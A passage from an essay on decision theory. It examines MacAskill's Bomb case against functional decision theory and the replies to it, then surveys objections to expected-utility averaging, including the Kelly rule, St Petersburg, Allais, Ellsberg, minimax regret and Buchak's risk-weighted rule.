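In *Bomb*, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor forecast her choice by running a simulation of her. He put a bomb in Left if he forecast that she would take Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. His error rate was one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴). In a note, he told her that he had forecast Right and had therefore put a bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, but she is the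 last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

CDT and EDT both favour paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT favours Left. If the agent's decision function returned "Left", it would have returned "Left" in the simulation too, and the predictor would have put no bomb in the box.

MacAskill thinks this violates a principle that any decision theory should respect, which he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each option will bring her should take the option with the highest payoff. She doesn't need expected utility theory, because she has nothing to average. One could object that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill answers that people are certain of whatever counts as their evidence, and that a similar principle would apply to people who are almost certain.

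### The average before the forecast

Let *D* be the amount of money whose loss the agent would consider as bad as burning to death. If her policy is to take Left, she loses *D* when the predictor makes a mistake and nothing otherwise. If her policy is to take Right, she loses $100. Taking Left is better on average when

$$10^{-24}\,D < 100$$

that is, when *D* is below 10²⁶ dollars. The world economy produces roughly 10¹⁴ dollars a year, so this is about a trillion years of output.

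About a hundred billion people have ever lived. If all of them had faced the predictor with a policy of taking Left, the chance that even one would have burned is about one in ten trillion. If they had all taken Right, they would have paid a total of $10 trillion. The case for Left is therefore overwhelming by the prior average. But an agent who follows that policy and sees the bomb will burn to death, even though she could have survived by paying $100 to take Right.

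She would like to follow a third policy of taking Left unless it contains a bomb. Whether that policy works depends on a detail missing from MacAskill's description.

### What the simulation sees

A commenter on the critique points out that we don't know whether the simulated agent sees a bomb in the Left box. If she sees an empty box, the predictor forecasts Left for nearly everybody, because any sensible person takes an empty box that costs nothing. A real agent who finds a bomb must then be the victim of a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake, and her response to the bomb has no connection with the forecast. If the simulated agent sees a bomb, the predictor is forecasting how the real agent would respond to one.

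| Policy | Average if he forecasts her response to an empty box | Average if he forecasts her response to a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left whatever she sees | −10⁻²⁴ × *D* | −10⁻²⁴ × *D* |
| Take Left if it is empty, Right if there is a bomb | −$10⁻²² | about −$100 |
| Take Right whatever she sees | −$100 | −$100 |

In the middle column, avoiding real bombs is the best policy as long as dying is worse than losing $100. FDT, UDT and CDT therefore all imply that she should take Right, and the case is not an objection to any of them. Their recommendations differ only in the right-hand column, where an agent who would avoid a real bomb will almost certainly find one.

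The note causes a further difficulty, because a predictor who always leaves an honest note about what the agent will do *after reading it* can't have such a low error rate for every possible reader. Someone whose policy is to do the opposite of whatever the note says will make him wrong every time. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post from August 2025, argues that honest notes must therefore be extremely rare. If they are, the best policy is to take Left when there is no note and Right when a note reports a bomb. On this view, MacAskill worked out FDT's recommendation for a problem without a note and then applied it to a problem with one.

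That criticism of the original wording is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection. We can have the predictor forecast only what the agent would do if she saw a bomb in Left and a note saying he had forecast Right. What she would do then is well defined even if she likes to contradict notes, since she would take Left. The rest of this section uses that version.

### How she came to be there

Demski requires every problem to come with a construction, an account of how agents get into it, and he applies this requirement to Bomb in his comments on the critique. MacAskill describes the problem from the point of view of someone who has already seen the bomb. But he also gives the predictor's error rate, which implies that things could have gone differently, and Demski thinks we may include those other possibilities in the average. If the problem mentioned only a bomb and a $100 fee, with no predictor,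 FDT would recommend paying. CDT and EDT treat the two problems as the same once the agent has seen the bomb.

Demski also compares the disagreement to one in game theory. We can draw the case as a tree, with the forecast as a chance event whose odds depend on the agent's strategy. Taking Left is the best strategy for the whole tree. Unlike FDT, CDT also requires a strategy to be the best way to continue from every point in the tree, including points that a player following that strategy will almost never reach.

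Demski accepts a version of Guaranteed Payoffs for problems that contain no uncertainty from the start. Bomb isn't one of them, because the predictor may err. If he never erred, a person who would take Left could never face a bomb, because he would not have put one there. Demski thinks it can be good when a problem can't be set up for an agent in this way, because the agent's theory has then made a bad situation impossible.

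Schwarz rejects the starting point of this defence. He thinks that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice in it is right. An agent who sees a bomb in the Left box cannot choose for it to be empty, just as a blackmail victim cannot choose not to have been blackmailed.

Schwarz's view would be too strong without qualification, because the history of a situation is often evidence about it. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, an agent who didn't know how the predictor fills the opaque box would have no idea what it might contain. His view is most plausible in Bomb, where the agent can see what is in the boxes and so learns nothing more from their history about what she will get.

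We can also test Demski's requirement by varying the bomb's history. Suppose two people face identical bombs and identical fees, but the predictor placed the first bomb and a warehouse accident put the second in its box. Under FDT, the first person should burn and the second should pay $100. Someone who had forgotten where her bomb came from would need to find out before deciding whether to save her own life. Demski can accept this because he is scoring policies, and the two people need different ones. But the person facing the bomb, like the person who refuses the mugger, can agree with the score and still ask why she should act on it now.

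### Could she be the simulation?

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that the agent facing the bomb may be the predictor's simulation, which is also a reason an updating agent may have for paying the mugger. The simulation sees the same bomb and reads the same note, so the agent doesn't know that she will burn.

The post compares Bomb to a case called *Identical Rooms*. A fair coin determines which of two identical rooms an agent wakes up in, and a pill has made her forget how she got there. She may take a box, which contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking it is worth $4,950 on average. Asking her what she should do given that the coin landed tails would be pointless, because she can't tell how it landed. The post claims that MacAskill makes the same mistake when he says that the agent in Bomb takes Left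 knowing that she will burn.

The strength of this defence depends on what the agent expects herself to do. Suppose she cares only about what happens to the real agent and reasons causally, treating her counterpart's choice as fixed.

If she expects that she would take Right, then the simulation sees a bomb and the real agent almost certainly sees one too, so she could equally well be either. If she is the simulation, taking Left saves the real agent $100. If she is real, taking Left costs her *D* instead of $100. Left is better only if

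$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 100 > \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D - 100)$$

so burning to death would have to be less bad than losing $200. She should take Right.

If she expects that she would take Left, the simulation still sees a bomb, but the real agent almost never does. So if she sees a bomb, she is nearly certain to be the simulation. She should then take Left, because that causes the predictor to leave the real box empty, while taking Right would cause him to put a bomb in it, and the real agent is going to take that box.

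Whether a person expects to take Left or Right, she has an equally good causal reason to do what she expects, so the defence gives someone who expects to take Right no reason to switch to Left. To recommend Left to everyone, we have to let the two choices vary together, as EDT and FDT do. The chance of being a simulation does matter, because it leads EDT to recommend Left, as FDT does.

There are three main replies. The commenter who asked what the simulation sees notes that some people are selfish in a way that depends on who they are, and not just on what happens in the world. Such a person reasons that if she is the simulation, she will vanish once she has chosen, so her choice won't matter to her, but if she is real, Left will kill her. She therefore takes Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to complete histories of the world, and a history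 doesn't mark which person is "me". The commenter thinks this is a limitation if the theory is meant for humans, whose values plausibly include such selfishness, but not if it is meant for machines, which needn't be built that way. Another commenter answers that even a selfish person would want to bind herself, before she opens her eyes, to taking Left. The two agree, however, that if she hasn't done so, it is rational for her to take Right.

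The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, makes the same point about self-interest and adds that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent, who is conscious, knows she is real. A defender could reply that any model accurate enough to predict a conscious person must be conscious too, but that is a controversial claim about minds, and it would be odd if the right choice of box depended on it.

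A reader of the 2025 post proposes a version without a simulation, in which the predictor works out the agent's choice by analysing her brain. FDT seems to recommend Left for the same reason as before, but she no longer has any particular reason to think she might be a simulation. Defenders disagree about this version. Stuart Armstrong, commenting on the critique, says that an agent should take Left if the predictor simulated her, because she is almost certainly the simulation, but Right if he didn't and she knows what he forecast. Other defenders say that FDT never relied on the possibility of being simulated.

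Some of them make the point without assuming a simulation. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a 2021 post, prompted a long exchange about whether the situation in a thought experiment has to be real. One commenter argues that we can ask what a decision function returns for a given observation even if nobody makes that observation, just as we can ask what a calculator would display for a sum that nobody enters. For someone whose policy is to take Left, the scene with the bomb is almost entirely a figment of the predictor's imagination. Another commenter replies that whatever is happening to a person is real by definition.

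A reader put a similar argument to Schwarz, suggesting that a victim's own decision determines whether she is real or merely hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. That seems right about anyone who is actually looking at a bomb. We can evaluate a function on an observation that nobody makes, but a person who makes the observation can rule out being merely hypothetical.

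### Does Guaranteed Payoffs forbid too much?

Defenders of FDT also attack the principle. Several point out that it forbids Parfit's man in the desert from paying his driver, since he has no uncertainty left once he is home. The commenter Vaniver gives a case much closer to everyday life. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, in which she wins $2 if she calls it correctly and loses $1 if she doesn't. Nobody enforces the bet, so she can refuse to pay if she loses. But the predictor pays her winnings only if he forecast that she would pay after losing. The bet has no other effect on her life.

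An agent who pays her losses gains 50 cents on average. But an agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay after losing, because she knows by then that paying would leave her $1 worse off. The predictor foresees this and never pays her when she wins, so she can't profit from a bet that is plainly in her favour.

Another commenter gives the example of an honest person whom the authorities question about crimes. If she denies guilt whenever she is innocent and stays silent only when she is guilty, her silence amounts to a confession. To protect herself when she is guilty, she must also stay silent when she is innocent, even though a truthful denial would serve her better in that case.

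These cases show that Guaranteed Payoffs has drawbacks, but a defender can accept them. In ordinary life, people who pay such debts usually have further reasons to pay, as in the case of Bob's lottery ticket. A person who expects more questions likewise has a causal reason to stay silent today. If we remove all such effects, the agent who has lost the coin toss is in the same position as the agent in the counterfactual mugging, with smaller stakes. Someone who thinks it is rational to refuse the mugger will also think it is rational to refuse to pay the dollar.

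The examples are more damaging to MacAskill's claim that the principle should constrain *any* plausible theory. Thoughtful people disagree about whether an agent should honour a losing bet with a good predictor. A principle that settles this question in advance belongs to one side of the dispute, so it can't be a neutral standard for judging the other.

### A loss in a very rare branch

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* relies mostly on the fact that people who would take Left almost never see a bomb. It quotes Vaniver, who says that blaming FDT for the one case in a trillion trillion is like calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed. Demski similarly compares the complaint to that of a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational.

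Bomb is difficult because the agent learns of her bad luck while she can still escape it for $100. Both comparisons leave this out, since the passengers and the gambler learn of theirs too late to act on it. If she doesn't pay, she is more like a passenger who hears at the gate that this particular plane will crash and boards it because planes rarely crash.

Bentham's Bulldog says that the rarity of the case "doesn't matter", because the agent knows she is in it. The same post gives another example, in which nothing is rare. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time then wakes only the people he forecasts will painfully cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, when doing so will bring them no benefit. FDT recommends cutting off the leg. If waking is worth *W* and losing the leg costs *L*, the policy of cutting averages 0.999(*W* − *L*)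 and refusing averages 0.001*W*. Cutting therefore has the higher average as long as *L* is less than about 99.9% of *W*.

The defence from rarity does not work here, because nearly everyone who follows the policy has to cut off a leg. But they have benefited from the policy, since without it they would almost certainly still be asleep, just as Parfit's man would still be in the desert. By Gauthier's later test, they should therefore cut off the leg. The agent who sees the bomb fails that test, since she would have been better off never adopting the policy of taking Left. The two examples therefore need different defences, and a person could consistently cut off the leg but refuse to take the bomb.

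#### Smaller stakes and larger probabilities

One commenter on the critique suspects that Bomb exploits a common bias. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid them $100 but had a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning them to death, although they accept far greater risks every day. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate, with an error rate of, say, 1%.

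| | 1,000 people who would take Left on seeing the fine | 1,000 people who would take Right on seeing the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Number who see the fine | 10 | 990 |
| Loss for each of them | $1,000 | $100 |
| Total loss | $10,000 | $99,000 |
| **Average loss per person** | **$10** | **$99** |

Each of the ten unlucky people in the left-hand column could save $900 by taking Right. The conflict between the policy and the act is the same as in Bomb, but without the tiny probabilities or the horrible death. If some people find Left easier to accept in this version, part of their resistance to it in Bomb came from the size of the loss. But the bias can't explain all of that resistance. A person who refuses to press the button is giving too much weight to a tiny chance of death, but someone who refuses to take the bomb can see that it would certainly kill her.

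A better reason to distrust our reactions to Bomb is that nobody could know that a predictor was so accurate. Suppose the agent's prior gave a one-in-a-billion chance that the predictor is a fraud who puts a bomb in everyone's Left box. Taking Left is then the better policy only if *D* is below about $100 billion. If the chance is one in a million, the threshold falls to about $100 million. Since it would be reasonable to value one's life at more than that, FDT itself may recommend Right to a real person in a room with a bomb.

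Seeing the bomb should also make a person who would take Left strongly suspect fraud. If she first gave fraud a one-in-a-billion chance, she should now think it a million billion times more likely than an honest mistake. We find it hard to imagine ourselves in her place without sharing her suspicion, even though we are supposed to set it aside. This explains some of the feeling that taking Left is insane, but it doesn't answer the argument for Guaranteed Payoffs, which applies however the bomb got there.

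### Keeping faith with a past self

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026), the post that described such verdicts as cooperation with one's past self, proposes keeping FDT's recommendations but giving up the claim that they are rational choices. Almost everyone agrees that committing oneself in advance can be useful, so Schmied suggests that people make a single general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed themselves to. They will then act as FDT recommends. Decision theory would still determine which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" would determine when people should bind their future selves to irrational ones.

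Schmied rewrites Bomb to remove the gaps in the original. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do if she saw a live bomb in Left, with no mention of a simulation, and taking the Right box now covers her living room in glitter that takes hours to clean up. In his version, she panics, works out what she would have committed herself to, and reaches for the Right box anyway, but finds that she can't take it because that would betray her past self. She takes Left and dies. Schmied says it is an empirical question whether a real person could do this. He compares the mechanism to deciding in the evening to get up early, then getting up despite no longer feeling like it.

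This is the most sympathetic description yet of a person who takes the bomb. It also improves on the argument that she *would* have agreed beforehand, because someone who has made the general commitment actually agreed to something. But it has two weaknesses.

Loyalty to a past self is at most one reason among others, and people normally think such reasons give way when enough is at stake. A person who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should break the promise to save a life, including her own. If the general commitment has exceptions like this, the predictor will predict that she would use one in Bomb and will put the bomb in the box. The commitment is therefore useful only if it has no exceptions, and it is hard to see why loyalty to oneself should be stricter than loyalty to others. It may even be weaker, since the person who receives a promise can usually release the person who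 made it, and here the agent is both.

The timing of the commitment also matters, because the predictor in Bomb died long ago. If he examined the agent before she made her commitment and didn't foresee it, the commitment had no influence on what he put in the box. Schmied replies that nobody has been modelling people closely enough, before they commit themselves, for this to make a difference. That is true of the real world, but a critic can specify that the predictor in the thought experiment modelled the agent that closely before she committed herself.

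A reader of Schmied's post wrote a different ending, in which the agent decides that the predictor knows her better than she knows herself, concludes that her commitment must have been weaker than she thought, and takes Right. This is a sensible inference. Suppose she believed beforehand that there was a one in a million chance that her resolve would fail. Once she sees the bomb, it is about a million trillion times more likely that she will fail than that the predictor made a mistake. So even someone sincerely committed to taking Left should expect to take Right after seeing the bomb. That expectation would make holding out much harder, though it isn't a reason to give in.

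Schmied doesn't regard the proposal as the whole truth. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, his introduction to the series of posts that includes it, he says that the full theory makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, which he goes on to argue for. So he offers commitment as a starting point for discussion, and he still hopes to show that taking Left is correct.

### What each side must accept

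Someone who recommends Left has to accept a sacrifice that benefits nobody. When people give up their lives for a cause, somebody usually benefits. But the agent in Bomb is the last person alive, and if the predictor didn't simulate her, the only gain from her policy is a saving of $100 in branches that didn't happen. A defender of Left can explain why it was good to be a person who would take Left, but not how taking it now would benefit her or anyone else.

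Suppose that, before the forecast, a follower of CDT could buy a lock that would force her to take Left whatever she saw, and that the predictor would take the lock into account. The lock would be worth almost $100 to her, so she should buy it for $50, even though it would burn her to death once in a trillion trillion times. Critics of FDT therefore agree that this risk is worth running to save a modest sum, but they deny that an agent should take Left and burn when she can still take Right. Anyone who recommends Right must then accept that a rational agent without a lock will nearly always pay $100 that a less rational one keeps.

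The critic's position seems easier to accept, because although being rational costs a person $100, she can see that the money saves her from the bomb. But this judgement takes the view of someone already in the room with the bomb, and defenders of FDT will say that this is the wrong point of view to judge from. Schwarz admits, about the similar case of a blackmailer who demands $1, that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

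## Whether the average is the right summary of good and bad outcomes

In Bomb, taking the Left box is the better policy because a great many savings of $100 can outweigh one horrible death when outcomes are averaged. The two sides of the dispute over Bomb disagree about when to take the average. A more basic objection is that averaging is a mistake, because an option with a slightly lower average may have a far better worst case.

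### The long run

An old defence of averaging is that it gives better results in the long run. Suppose someone repeatedly bets on the colour of the ball without touching it first, and puts it back in the bag after each draw. She gains 100 or loses 50 on each bet, so no single bet yields the average of 85. But after ten bets, the chance that she is behind someone who refused them all is only about one in 100,000.

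The *law of large numbers* generalises this. Take a series of independent bets with the same probabilities and payoffs, each with an average of *μ*, and let $\bar{X}_n$ be the average payoff from the first *n* of them. For any margin *ε*, however small,

$$P\left(|\bar{X}_n - \mu| < \varepsilon\right) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

So if she goes on betting for long enough, she will almost certainly gain close to 85 per bet.

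The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility gives several reasons why the law of large numbers doesn't justify averaging in general. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and the possible outcomes differ each time. The bets also have to be independent, and many real choices aren't. If one course of antibiotics fails, the next is more likely to fail too, because resistant bacteria may have spread. The values of the payoffs have to add up, but a tenth prize of $1 million is worth less to most people than the first. Finally, the law makes it only highly probable that the average result will be close to the expected value, and an unlucky run could in principle go on forever.

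The lack of repetition matters less for small decisions, because the law of large numbers also covers a series of different bets, provided that they are independent and none is large enough to outweigh the rest. Someone who makes thousands of minor choices can therefore expect averaging to work well overall, even if she never faces the same choice twice. But this gives her no reason to average when one choice matters more than all the others together. The clearest example is a choice that might kill her, because she couldn't make up the loss later.

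The argument also assumes that people should prefer whatever will almost certainly turn out better. The example of Jill's three drugs showed that picking the option that is most often best is a bad rule for a single choice. In a long series of bets, this rule can even favour the option with the lower average.

### Staking everything

In each of 20 rounds, a gambler can bet any fraction of her money, at even odds, on an event that happens 60% of the time. Each dollar she stakes becomes $1.20 on average, so she gets the highest average by staking everything every time. This multiplies her average wealth by 1.2²⁰, or about 38. But she loses everything unless she wins all 20 rounds, which has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. If she does win them all, she ends up with about a million times what she started with.

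The *Kelly rule*, which John Kelly published in 1956, instead picks the fraction that makes wealth grow fastest in the typical case. Over many rounds, the gambler wins about 60% of the time. If she always stakes a fraction *f*, her wealth therefore typically grows in each round by a factor of

$$(1+f)^{0.6}(1-f)^{0.4}$$

The factor is highest when *f* is one fifth, where it is about 1.02, or growth of 2% a round. The table shows the results for a gambler who starts with $1.

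| Fraction staked each round | Average wealth after 20 rounds | Wealth after the typical 12 wins and 8 losses |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth | $2.19 | $1.50 |
| A half | $6.73 | $0.51 |
| Everything | $38.34 | $0 |

The law of large numbers doesn't help the gambler who stakes everything, because her winnings multiply instead of adding up. It does apply to the logarithm of wealth, since multiplying wealth by a factor adds a fixed amount to its logarithm. Over a long enough series of bets, someone who follows the Kelly rule will therefore almost certainly be richer than someone who stakes half or everything, even though staking half or everything gives a higher average wealth.

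This shows that average *money* is a poor guide for most people, but not that average *utility* is. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that each extra dollar brings less satisfaction the richer someone is, and that the utility of wealth is its logarithm. A gambler with that utility function who maximises expected utility will follow the Kelly rule and stake exactly a fifth each time.

Suppose the figures in the table are units of utility, so that the millionth unit is worth as much to the gambler as the first. Staking everything still looks reckless, but it is hard to say why it would be a mistake. The Kelly rule nearly always does better, but citing that as the reason just applies the "most often best" test again. Part of our reaction may come from imagining the units as money, which matters less to people as they get more of it.

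### A game with an infinite average

Bernoulli was responding to the *St Petersburg game*, which his cousin Nicolas had described in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on the *n*th toss, the player gets 2ⁿ dollars. The average payoff is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 4 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

which is infinite. Someone who maximised average money would pay any price to play, although three quarters of players get $4 or less.

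With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, a player who has no other money should value the game at only $4. Real casinos also have limited money, and if the casino can't pay more than 2³⁰ dollars, a little over a billion, the average payout is just $31.

Neither answer works if the prizes are 2ⁿ units of *utility* and have no upper limit, because the average is again infinite and no longer ranks options sensibly. In the *Petrograd game*, for example, every prize is one unit larger. This game is better however the coin lands, but its average is also infinite, so the average doesn't rank it higher.

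The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility describes several repairs, such as putting an upper limit on utility. Mark Colyvan instead compares two options by averaging the difference between them in each state. The difference is always 1 in favor of the Petrograd game, so his rule ranks it higher. When the number of states is finite, his rule agrees with ordinary averaging.

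Others would treat very small probabilities as zero. This has an awkward consequence in Bomb, where an agent who ignores the chance of a mistaken forecast when choosing a policy finds no downside to taking Left, however terrible the death would be.

### The argument from axioms

Long-run arguments have fallen out of favour, according to the philosopher Lara Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, and philosophers now mostly defend expected utility through axioms. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern set out conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries:

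- **Completeness:** Given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** If B is somewhere between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when she would otherwise get some third thing, C, in both cases.

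They proved that a person satisfies all four conditions if and only if we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof doesn't require her to repeat any choice, so unlike the long-run argument, it covers single decisions.

Independence does much of the work. In symbols, it says that for any probability *p* above zero,

$$A \succsim B \iff \{A, p;\; C, 1-p\} \succsim \{B, p;\; C, 1-p\}$$

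where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". The reasoning behind it is that nobody ever gets both A and C from a lottery. If the lottery gives her C, it makes no difference which one she chose. If it doesn't, she gets A or B, and she prefers A. The post *Why you must maximize expected utility* describes the axioms as telling people how to steer the future in a consistent direction.

The theorem takes its utilities from a person's preferences between lotteries, so it doesn't show that people should average how good the outcomes are. The traveller in the first section was indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. We put Bangkok three quarters of the way up her scale, but that assumed she averages. If she gives a chance *p* a weight of *p*² instead, the same indifference puts Bangkok only 9/16 of the way up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's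 entry similarly notes that someone who can be described as maximising expected utility can also be described as doing something else, with different beliefs and values.

So the argument depends on its axioms, and the objection to independence is better than the following objection to continuity. Some people reject continuity because they think no chance of winning $10 is worth any risk of death, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* observes that the same people would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

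#### Allais's lotteries

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to independence in 1953. In this version, a draw from 100 tickets determines the prize.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Riskier choice | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
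| 10% chance of $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer the sure million to the riskier lottery, but they prefer the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, so by the independence axiom it shouldn't affect the choice. Without that column, the two pairs are identical, so no assignment of utilities makes both of the popular choices better on average.

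Defenders of averaging can reply that we have described the outcomes badly. Someone who gives up a sure million and gets nothing also regrets it, so her $0 is worse than the $0 in the other pair. This may well be true of many people. But if we can always redescribe outcomes this way, expected utility theory no longer rules anything out.

Allais thought people reasonably care about how spread out the possible results are, as well as their average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory illustrates this with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to an even chance of none or two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to describe both as valuing the second cup less than the first.

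Diminishing utility also can't easily explain ordinary caution about money. Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected utility maximiser would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 whatever her wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt takes this result as strong evidence that utility functions can't fully account for plausible levels of caution.

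### Rules that look at the worst case

The simplest alternative to averaging is *maximin*, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. It gets Jill's case right, because drug A's worst result is 90 and the other drugs' worst result is death. But it ignores probabilities, so someone following it would refuse the bet on the ball even if the bag held a million red balls and one black one.

The rule is more reasonable when nobody knows the probabilities. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but also on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of black gives both choices the higher average, because it would have to be below 1/3 for the first and above 1/3 for the second.

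A more moderate worst-case rule makes sense of both choices. The agent works out the lowest average each bet could have under any possible mix of balls, and she picks the bet whose lowest average is highest. If winning is worth 1, red scores 1/3 and black 0, while "black or yellow" scores 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3. When the probabilities are known, this rule is the same as ordinary averaging, so it is not an alternative in problems like Bomb that specify the probabilities.

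#### Minimax regret

Another rule, *minimax regret*, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's *regret* in a given state is the difference between its result and the best result available in that state. Jill again prescribes drug A, since her largest regret is 10 with it and 100 with either of the others. In the bet on the ball, the largest regret is 50 for accepting and 100 for refusing, so the rule favours accepting. But it would favour accepting even if nearly all the balls were black.

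Minimax regret also has a stranger defect. University of Washington's *Risk Weighted Expected Utility*, a problem set for students, mentions *Chernoff's condition*, which says that someone who chooses A over B and C should still choose A when B is the only alternative. Expected utility satisfies this condition, but minimax regret doesn't. For example, a farmer who uses minimax regret to choose between crops, without knowing what the summer will be like, might choose crop A over B and C but switch to B if C were unavailable.

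| Crop | Dry summer | Wet summer | Largest regret without rice | Largest regret with rice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Rye | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Rice | 0 | 10 | – | 8 |

A farmer might plant wheat if rice isn't available and rye if it is, although she doesn't want to grow rice in either case. The same pattern would be a serious problem for a method of ranking decision theories, because its ranking of two theories could depend on whether we had also included a third.

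### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

Buchak proposes a rule that uses every outcome and its probability but lets people give more weight to the worse ones. *Buchak on risk and rationality (2014)*, a blog post, explains it by first rewriting the formula for expected utility. List an option's possible utilities from worst to best as $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_k$. Start with the worst, which the agent is sure to get at least. Then add each improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well:

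$$EU = u_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{k} P(\text{at least } u_j)\,(u_j - u_{j-1})$$

For the bet on the ball, this is −50 + 0.9 × 150, which is 85 as before. Buchak changes only the weights:

$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{k} r\bigl(P(\text{at least } u_j)\bigr)\,(u_j - u_{j-1})$$

The *risk function* *r* turns probabilities into weights. It never decreases as the probability rises, and it gives 0 a weight of 0 and 1 a weight of 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the rule is ordinary averaging. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², possible improvements get less weight than their probability, and the bet on the ball is worth −50 + 0.81 × 150, or 71.5. An agent with this function still accepts the bet, but she needs the chance of red to be above about 58%, while someone who averages needs only about 33%.

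The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry suggests thinking of the risk function as dividing a person's concern among her possible future selves. It specifies how much weight she gives to the luckiest. On Buchak's view, this is a third attitude alongside beliefs and values, and rational people can differ in it.

Squared weights fit most people's choices in Allais's example. Suppose $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 2. Then the sure million scores 1 and the riskier choice scores 0.99. The 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.012.

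However, squared weights barely change the verdict on Bomb. If the probability of the worst outcome is tiny, squaring roughly doubles its weight. Taking Left is then the better policy as long as burning to death is less bad than losing 5 × 10²⁵ dollars, compared with 10²⁶ dollars under plain averaging. A risk function would have to give the worst outcome far more weight than squaring does to reverse the verdict. If burning to death is as bad as losing $10 billion, for example, the weight would have to be more than 10¹⁶ times the probability. A function could do this and still treat most ordinary gambles almost exactly as averaging does. Squared weights have a larger effect on the St Petersburg game, giving it a value of 3 even when its prizes are in utility. If the prizes were 4ⁿ, its value would be infinite again.

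#### Is the rule just averaging in disguise?

Richard Pettigrew argues that we can describe anyone who follows Buchak's rule as maximising expected utility if we include the whole gamble in the description of each outcome. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, agrees that his method reproduces the person's preferences, but doubts that the new utilities measure anything. In her example, outcomes with utilities of 3, 5 and 6 get new utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome now has the lowest utility. Moving the zero point of the original scale, which should make no difference, changes the order of the new utilities again.

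Pettigrew also argues that averages are better estimates. Suppose that a bet on either side of a fair coin pays 100 or nothing, and not betting is worth 50. With squared weights, each bet has a risk-weighted value of 25 and an average of 50. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 6,250 for the risk-weighted values and 5,000 for the averages.

Buchak replies that an option's score is for choosing between options and isn't a forecast of what the option will yield. A cautious agent also cares more about errors on bad outcomes than on good ones, so she won't accept a measure that treats them alike. This seems right, but as Buchak acknowledges, it means we can no longer think of the agent as trying to estimate accurately how well each option will turn out, if accuracy means the same thing for good and bad outcomes.

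### Changing plans without a predictor

Averaging has one advantage that these replies don't address. When no predictor or forgetfulness is involved, the plan with the best average never prescribes an act that looks worse once the evidence is in, whereas the best plan by Buchak's rule can.

Rhoda, an agent whose name Buchak borrows from the philosopher Rachael Briggs, uses squared weights. A fair coin is about to land. If it lands heads, Rhoda gets 45 units of utility. If it lands tails, she can choose either 30 for certain or a gamble with a 0.8 chance of 45 and a 0.2 chance of nothing.

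Before the toss, planning to gamble gives her a 0.9 chance of 45, which is worth 0.81 × 45 = 36.45. Planning to take the 30 guarantees her 30 and gives her an even chance of 15 more, which is worth 30 + 0.25 × 15 = 33.75. So she plans to gamble. But after tails, the gamble is worth only 0.64 × 45 = 28.8, so she would rather have the 30.

| | Take the 30 | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average before the toss | 37.5 | 40.5 |
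| Average after tails | 30 | 36 |
| Risk-weighted value before the toss | 33.75 | 36.45 |
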